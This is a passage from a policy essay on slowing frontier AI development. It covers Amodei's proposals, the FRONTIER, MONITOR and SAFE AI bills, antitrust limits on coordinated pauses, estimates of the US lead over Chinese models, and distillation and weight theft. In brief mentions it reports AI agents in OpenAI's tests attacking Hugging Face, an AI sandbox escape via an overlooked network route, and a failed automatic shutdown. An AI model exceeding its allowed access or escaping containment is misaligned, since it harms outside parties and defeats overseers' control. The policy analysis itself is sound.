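Amodei had proposed going further earlier in September, after the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The plan's three steps, which need not come strictly in order, are outside evaluators embedded in each company, joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that some forms of joint limits are "legally challenging" and need government support. Amodei's five principles for a law, set out in November, are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

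The first three principles would give a regulator evidence, and the last two would slow companies down. The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and the fifth principle ties the pace to progress on safety. Because the law would cover every American frontier developer, none of them could get ahead while another waited.

The law would not bind China. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips, and he wants to keep those controls in place during negotiations. But by the AI Futures Project's figures, the wait could use up much or all of the American lead. Amodei's position is easier to defend if the United States can use its advantage in compute to make up lost time, or if followers slow down when they have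 less to copy.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

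| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model found to be dangerous | Any release of an advanced model | Any use of a new model, even inside the company; growth limits can apply at any time |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What the government can do | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Refuse permission to release | Set safety standards, block releases, order emergency halts, limit growth |

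The MONITOR Act would slow sales more than research, because a company waiting for a licence could keep using the model to build the next one. Internal use can also cause harm, as when agents running inside OpenAI's own tests attacked Hugging Face. The SAFE draft covers internal use, which is where recursive self-improvement happens.

It is also the only one of the three that mentions pace. The regulator, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre CAISI, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. A bound on inputs would resemble a research compute cap, which officials can check by counting chips, but a company that found a much more efficient method could still advance rapidly under it. A bound on capabilities would limit that company too, if anyone could measure the growth accurately enough. CAISI could also require a set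 level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Hashim and colleagues mention no clause in any of the proposals that ties American limits to what foreign developers do. The SAFE draft might not need one, because a regulator that sets the limits can also loosen them when a rival gets close. This would work like the rival clauses in company policies, except that an official would decide instead of the company that profits. A follower would also learn that the limits last only while it stays behind. Under the other two bills, the government would judge each model's danger, and it would find it hard to take a foreign lead into account without allowing a dangerous model.

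Timing may matter more than any of these differences. The SAFE draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the limits on growth would begin in September 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so if its forecast is right, the limits would begin after the period they are meant to govern.

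Congress is unlikely to move that fast in any case. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats will then control both chambers and could pass a bill. However, Trump opposes new regulation and could veto it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the Accord that consensus was elusive.

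The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill introduced in July with a sponsor from each party, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September gives the requirement some justification. The bill would make a halt possible but would not specify when to order one.

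### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its interests. Critics have accused Anthropic of this for years, as Amodei acknowledges. The accusation has two versions, which need different answers.

One concern is that frontier companies want rules that only they can afford. Amodei's September essay gives this some support, since it presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit on everyone's speed would help the current leaders stay ahead, because a smaller American company could not overtake them by developing AI faster.

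Defenders point out that the strictest duties fall on the largest companies. California's framework rule starts at $500 million in revenue. The original FRONTIER Act of July also set requirements by developer size, and a sponsor, Scott Franklin, said that it covered only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This answers the worry about costs but is less convincing about speed limits, because the companies just behind the leaders would lose most from one.

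Another concern is that companies ask for regulation to get a weak law that blocks a strong one. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Hashim also feared that passing it would prevent stronger rules later.

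Amodei's November principles partly address this objection. Under them, a federal law would set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. The three proposals in Congress also leave stronger state laws in force, whereas the first FRONTIER Act aimed at uniform national standards.

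Both versions of the charge matter less if someone other than the companies writes the standards. The coalition's letter asked for this, along with mandatory independent audits. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, liked the companies' suggestion of independent monitors but wanted a law requiring every company to have them. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce risk, so the better test is who can tighten it afterwards. The SAFE draft is less open to the charge by that test than a law that left standards to the companies.

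### Why rivals may not simply agree to stop

If Congress doesn't act, the companies could try to agree on a slowdown themselves, but American competition law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing the justification.

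A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, therefore thinks a court might treat it as a limit on output, and works out how the risk varies across GovAI's four versions of a coordinated pause:

- If each lab decides alone under public pressure, there is little risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
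- If each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who can trigger pauses, the labs have a better defence. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.
- If the labs agree with each other to pause, they risk condemnation per se.
- If a statute requires the pause, the problem largely disappears.

The same features that would make a pause hold also create the legal danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need to see whether a rival has stopped, and a grim trigger needs an agreed response to cheating. Notices, inspections and penalties would all help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

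Even an offer to pause carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, which had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war if its main rival cooperated. Anthropic's statement that it would probably pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so is similar in form, though its purpose is very different.

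Safety might not work as a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. The government has also challenged agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 it settled a suit accusing American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, though the technology they allegedly delayed was one that protected the public.

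The labs have legal arguments too. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court restated that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because college sport cannot exist without some agreement among rivals. Felstead also thinks a court might be more lenient towards monitored pauses triggered by test results, since the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who buy nothing from the labs. But before any court decides, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, so good legal arguments may not be enough to persuade them.

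The Accord's six signatories can meet to compare safety practices with fairly little antitrust risk, but if they agreed to a common limit on how fast they develop AI, White House approval would not protect them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials could not make an agreement lawful by tacitly approving it, unless Congress had given them that authority.

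The government could lower the antitrust risk in steps. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants the guidance to state when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. Such guidance would reassure companies about federal prosecution but would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

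The Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase supply, and nobody has tested whether the act could cover one that holds a product back.

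A law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would be the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. The growth limits in the SAFE draft would likewise protect companies that kept to a pace set by CAISI. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because the industry is already concentrated and a broad exemption could cover ordinary collusion. A narrow law would have to state which tests trigger a pause and what ends it, which companies have so far decided only for themselves.

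## Measurements of the lead: months and compute

The further ahead American developers are, the longer they can slow down before a rival overtakes them. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models two to ten months behind, and two estimates for the same model differ by six months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, which could allow a longer slowdown if the ratio holds.

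### Counting back to an earlier model

The usual way to measure a lead in months is to find how much earlier a leading model first scored as well as a follower's newest model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the top score to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

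The measured lag depends on the date of the count. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by one day each day since.

Other groups count back in similar ways using different tests. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index and, since October, has had a separate index for hacking, listed in its *Open-weight models*. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares hacking skills, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes its latest range. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

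| Source | Followers | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
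| Import AI, quoting AISI | Open-weight models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 |

Some of the spread arises because labs' releases raise the frontier in steps, weeks or months apart, and a follower's score usually falls between two steps. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 more than eight months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so the lag is either five months or more than eight, depending on which model is used for comparison. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends fitting smooth lines to the US and Chinese scores and measuring the distance between the lines.

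A rough version of that calculation is possible with Epoch AI's figures. The average open-weight gap since January was 8 points, and the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. That gives

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months,

nearly three months more than Epoch AI's own count. The conversion also changes as progress speeds up. Between April and September 2026, the frontier rose from about 159 to 169, nearly twice the earlier rate, and at that pace 8 points are less than four months. The scores themselves are uncertain too. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap, though errors that affect every model alike would cancel out.

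### Two months behind or eight

The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ most. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates a lag of 2.2 months using another Artificial Analysis index. CAISI found the model closest in capability to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

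CAISI's method comes from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task so that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

It reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

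The gap varies greatly between tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

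Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics contest, so it is no longer useful for comparing them. DeepSeek's report did not include the last three tests, on which its model did worst. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions. A developer can train towards a public test, or its training data may happen to contain the questions. The forum post's results fit this explanation, since the lag is nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones.

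CAISI's figure could also be too high because two of its five equally weighted subjects, hacking and abstract reasoning, rest on one test each, and DeepSeek's model did badly on both. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw any scores. It also ran the model itself on cloud-based chips, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results. These steps reduced the risk of poor hosting, which can make open-weight models look weaker than they are. For unfamiliar work, which includes most research, the lead that spring was probably closer to eight months than two.

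Gaps in percent are harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. A small difference in percent can correspond to a large difference in reliability. On the science questions above, the models are six points apart, but DeepSeek's model gets two and a half times as many answers wrong. Gaps in percent also shrink as models near the top score on a test. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore divides the history of AI into eras with different benchmarks.

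### The lead in a dangerous skill

A slowdown usually depends on one capability, so a leader needs to know its lead in that capability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's general index when its weights came out in July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested its hacking ability that month and found a much larger gap. The model had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It never managed to run its own code on the target, whereas the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

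In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public can't use those models without safeguards, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

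AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. It warned that this trend did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's results suggest that they had not done so by July.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these comparisons use released models. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes, so

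real lead = lead by release dates + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release.

If an American lab keeps a finished model for four months before release and a Chinese lab keeps its own for one, the American lab's real lead is three months longer than the gap between the release dates.

Slowing down can distort this measure. While Anthropic holds back new frontier models from the public, its published scores don't rise even if its internal models improve, so a Chinese lab may appear to be catching up when it isn't. This could matter for Anthropic's policy, in which one promise to delay lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead. A Chinese lab could also hold back a strong model. A comparison of open-weight models leaves out Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, whose weights Alibaba kept private.

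The lag may soon grow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Nine times the compute

Parrack argues that the United States can afford to pace AI development because its real advantage is compute, and a few months of research progress matter less. Several companies share the country's ninefold advantage, so one leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides' models are equally capable. That is close to the square root of 3.5, the same rule that Gan uses:

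speed relative to the rival = √(own research compute ÷ rival's research compute).

An American lab could therefore give up much of its research compute and still keep pace:

| American lab's research compute, as a share of its full-speed level | Ratio to the Chinese lab's | Speed relative to the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 29% | 1 | 1 |
| 23% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

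Parrack suggests something like the second row, where the lab's lead still grows and 43% of its research compute is free for safety and security. The last row corresponds to Larsen and Dean's 15% cap. By this formula, the capped lab would lose about one month of its lead every eleven months. The earlier calculation for the same cap gave a much worse outcome because it assumed that the Chinese lab kept its old schedule.

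The measured lag is some evidence against the formula, at least on its own. If American labs worked 1.9 times as fast, Chinese labs would cover 0.53 months of frontier progress each month, and the lag would grow by more than five months a year. In July 2025, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expected the gap to widen if technical trends held and export controls took effect. But Epoch AI estimated the open-weight lag at about three months that October and four months the following spring, and the gap in hacking narrowed.

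Two explanations are likely, and they have very different consequences for a slowdown. Compute may matter less to research than the square-root rule suggests, in which case a capped lab would fall behind sooner. Or Chinese labs may make up the difference by copying American ones, which would become harder if the Americans slowed down. The compute ratio may also have been smaller in earlier years.

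Parrack's second argument doesn't depend on research speed. If Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many of them, including several defenders for each Chinese attacker. Suppose China has one unit of compute and puts half of it into research. If the United States matched that half, the ratio of what remained for other uses would be

(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17.

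This ratio counts one American research programme. If four competing labs each matched China, it would be 14, which is still large. But more copies help only if the models are about equally capable. Running nine times as many copies of Kimi K3 might not have produced any of the attacks that the best American models managed, so having more copies would be a poor defence for a country whose models had fallen behind.

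### How the compute argument could fail

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. Parrack expects each American frontier lab to be able to match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own, but the fraction depends on how American compute is divided. A lab with a fifth of the American total would need 28% of its compute, and a lab with a tenth would need 56%. A tenth fits Parrack's other figures better, because if a lab with a fifth had only 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, that one Chinese company would hold half of China's compute.

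Pooling could therefore remove most of the advantage. Even without a cap, an American lab that had a tenth of the country's compute and used half of it for research would work at 0.95 times the speed of a pooled Chinese project. American companies could respond by pooling as well, but they would need legal protection from the government.

Failed export controls would do more damage. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post, cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the chips each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut this to 10 times, and direct sales of advanced chips would cut it to about twice. If the ratio of total American to Chinese compute fell from nine to two, and the ratio between individual labs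 fell in proportion, the American lab would have 0.8 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and could not keep up even at full speed. This would take time, since the projections cover only one year's new chips, not those already installed. Still, a country that wants to pace its labs for years has to protect its chip advantage for as long.

The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. At first, its speed advantage would make the lead easy to regain. If China got two months ahead and the American lab returned to full speed, the lab would gain 0.9 months on China for every month of work and catch up in a little over two months.

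However, the 1.9 figure applies only if the models are equally capable. If better models double research speed every four months, as in the earlier waiting-period example, a rival that was 3.7 months ahead would work as fast as the American lab with fewer chips. If the rival's lead grew any further, the American lab could not catch up through compute alone. The American lab would have to notice the loss of its lead and respond within about three months, and it might not get that much warning if the rival kept its best models private.

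### What present safety rules cost

Astral Codex Ten applies the compute ratio to existing rules such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Testing whether a model can help with attacks might cost a company about $25 million, or about 0.1% of the post's estimate of $25 billion or more for training GPT-6. People at the labs thought that delay and paperwork would raise the cost to about 1% of training, and outside audits and chip tracking might add another 1%. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold compute lead to about 9.8-fold.

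The post equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, so a 2% cost amounts to about three to six days. According to the post, even the direction of the effect may not be clear, because SB 53 also requires companies to report how they protect model weights, which may help keep them from Chinese spies.

The estimate covers rules on disclosure and testing, not a slowdown. Stronger safeguards already reduce a lead by more. If all frontier training needed the 20% extra compute that OpenAI's monitoring for Critical hacking ability uses, a tenfold compute lead would shrink to 8.3 times, a loss of one to two months on the post's scale. A research cap would reduce the lead much more.

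### What spending the lead can buy

A lead in months can be used only once. By Raschka's estimate, a leader could stop for about three months before a rival that kept its previous pace caught up, and by CAISI's estimate, about eight. Parrack thinks frontier labs are not on track to protect their models from a state, and that the lead can't be relied on until they are. If so, part of that time would have to go to security.

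A country with more compute than its rival can slow to the rival's speed without losing its lead for as long as the compute ratio lasts. If American labs slowed until they matched a Chinese lab working alone, the frontier would move at about 53% of its full speed. The 18-month takeoff that Gan models would then take about 34 months. This would gain 16 months, plus whatever part of its existing lead the United States was willing to give up. The gain would be larger if copying supplies as much of China's progress as Gan's calibration implies, because a Chinese lab working alone would then be slower than assumed here.

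*America First* regards the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model, so it asks whether the country could pace AI alone. Based on the compute figures, the United States might be able to do so for the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. But 16 months is far short of the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, Lifland would restart development and go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down. This fallback is close to what Parrack recommends. Parrack thinks the United States could do this without giving up too much, but Lifland expects it to leave much of the risk in place.

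## How followers catch up: open weights, distillation and theft

How long a lead lasts during a slowdown depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from their own research and how much comes from copying the leader's work. Followers can copy by downloading published models, training on a stronger model's answers, or stealing. When the leader stops, followers that depend on copying gradually run out of things to copy, but those that do their own research keep going.

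### Open weights

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid online service from 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Until then, the company could have withdrawn the model or banned a user who abused it, but it could do neither once other people had copies. If someone finds a dangerous ability in the model, Moonshot can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

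Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was close behind the frontier when it was released. It has 3 trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on one of its indexes, against 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that no open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier before. On the index that Raschka uses, the model was about three months behind the frontier.

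At one byte per parameter, the weights of such a model fill 3 terabytes, about the memory of 11 Nvidia B300 chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a chip of this kind rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, so 11 of them would cost about $80 an hour. Users can also turn to companies that host open models. SemiAnalysis reports that one of these, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day by August, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March.

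Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.AI's GLM and several of DeepSeek's. This supply could shrink. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that Chinese labs were starting to keep their best models private, and in November Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max private. Moonshot has so far released its best models openly.

### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigned to each possible answer. Today's version is closer to buying training data, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. A developer usually works through these steps:

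1. It collects questions and tasks in the area where its model is weak.
2. It sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
3. It trains its own model to predict those answers word by word, which is called supervised fine-tuning.
4. It improves the result with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on its own attempts.

In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this method appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it. The researchers warned that developers who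 rely on it too much end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Distillers can target a new model soon after its release. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, which moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the distillers went through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

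### The accusations and the Chinese reply

Anthropic published the first detailed figures in February 2026. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for other models' answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, control of computers, vision |
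| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. The government also accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

The widest accusation came in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was "the critical core" of the companies' development.

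China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to an American official, but had made no concrete commitment. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing systems.

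The evidence that these companies distilled American models is strong. Anthropic matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and to individual DeepSeek researchers. The agencies' list of exploited models is less reliable. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. It also includes one of OpenAI's open-weight models among those that Moonshot exploited.

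The claim about Kimi K3 is the hardest to settle. Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and a Moonshot employee joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers saw no evidence for the charge and pointed to K3's own technical innovations. Two weeks is far too short for the main training of such a model. Moonshot could still have collected some of Fable's answers and added a last round of fine-tuning in that time, so the agencies could be right that it used Fable but wrong about how much that mattered.

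### How much of the catch-up is distillation

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some developers outside China also think Washington exaggerates how much distillation matters. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from someone at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils, gives two reasons. First, American labs pay experts billions of dollars to write out solutions to train their models. Chinese labs distil because it is cheaper and easier, but they could hire their own experts if they lost access to American models. Second, the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model learns from its own attempts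 and another model's answers are of little use. DeepSeek showed with R1 that a model could learn to reason this way without borrowed examples, though less efficiently.

In *How distillation is used today*, the researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that the effect is shrinking. Fine-tuning on another model's answers is most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as research physics, where American models are far ahead, but a long process of further training remains after that. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning set at about a million prompts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were a small experiment by that measure, while MiniMax's 13 million could have filled several sets.

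The best evidence that followers rely on distillation is what happened when American companies made it harder. Z.AI planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The delay suggests that distillation was more than a convenience for Z.AI. But the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

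Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs most, because large technology companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos. That seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far. Distillation saves time and money, more for some companies than for others, and the companies that depend on it can probably replace it within months.

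### Theft

A thief who takes a model's weights gets the finished model at once. Stolen research methods take longer to help, because the thief still needs enough chips to use them. Parrack warns that stolen weights, stolen methods or distillation could let China close much or all of its gap with the United States overnight.

Weights are large, but they can still be stolen. A connection of one gigabit per second would move 3 terabytes in under seven hours. If a lab limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding its weights to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take 28 days and the lab would have a much better chance of noticing.

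More is publicly known about leaks and insiders than about states breaking into labs. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in 2022, Ding had copied hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese companies, and Google did not find out until late 2023. A state's theft of weights might never become public, so the few known cases are weak evidence of how often it happens.

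Break-ins are also getting faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude to go from one developer's stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, criminals used a victim's stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks. The victims were ordinary companies with weaker defences than a frontier lab, but a state would be a more capable attacker than these criminals.

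Parrack's judgement that frontier labs are not on track to withstand attacks by a state rests on a 2024 RAND study, and the labs have spent heavily on security since then. The sandbox escape at OpenAI in September is more recent evidence but not reassuring, because it used an overlooked network route of the kind a spy would look for.

### What copying does to a lead

A simple model shows why the dispute over copying matters for a slowdown. Its numbers are an illustration, because nobody has measured them. Let G be the lead in months of frontier progress. Each month it changes by

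v − e − kG,

where v is the leader's speed (1 at full speed), e is the speed the follower would reach on its own research, and k is the share of the gap that copying closes in a month. This has the same form as the copying rule behind Gan's estimates. The lead stops changing when

G = (v − e) ÷ k.

If e = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the lead at full speed settles at 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7 months. The follower then moves as fast as the leader, getting 0.3 of its speed from its own work and 0.7 from copying. Without copying, the lead would grow by 0.7 months every month, so copying greatly reduces the lead.

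But copying also makes the follower's speed depend on the leader's. If the leader drops to half speed, the follower eventually slows to half speed too, and the lead shrinks towards 2 months but no further. After a year the lead is still 3.5 months. A follower that made the same progress without copying would have caught up after 14 months.

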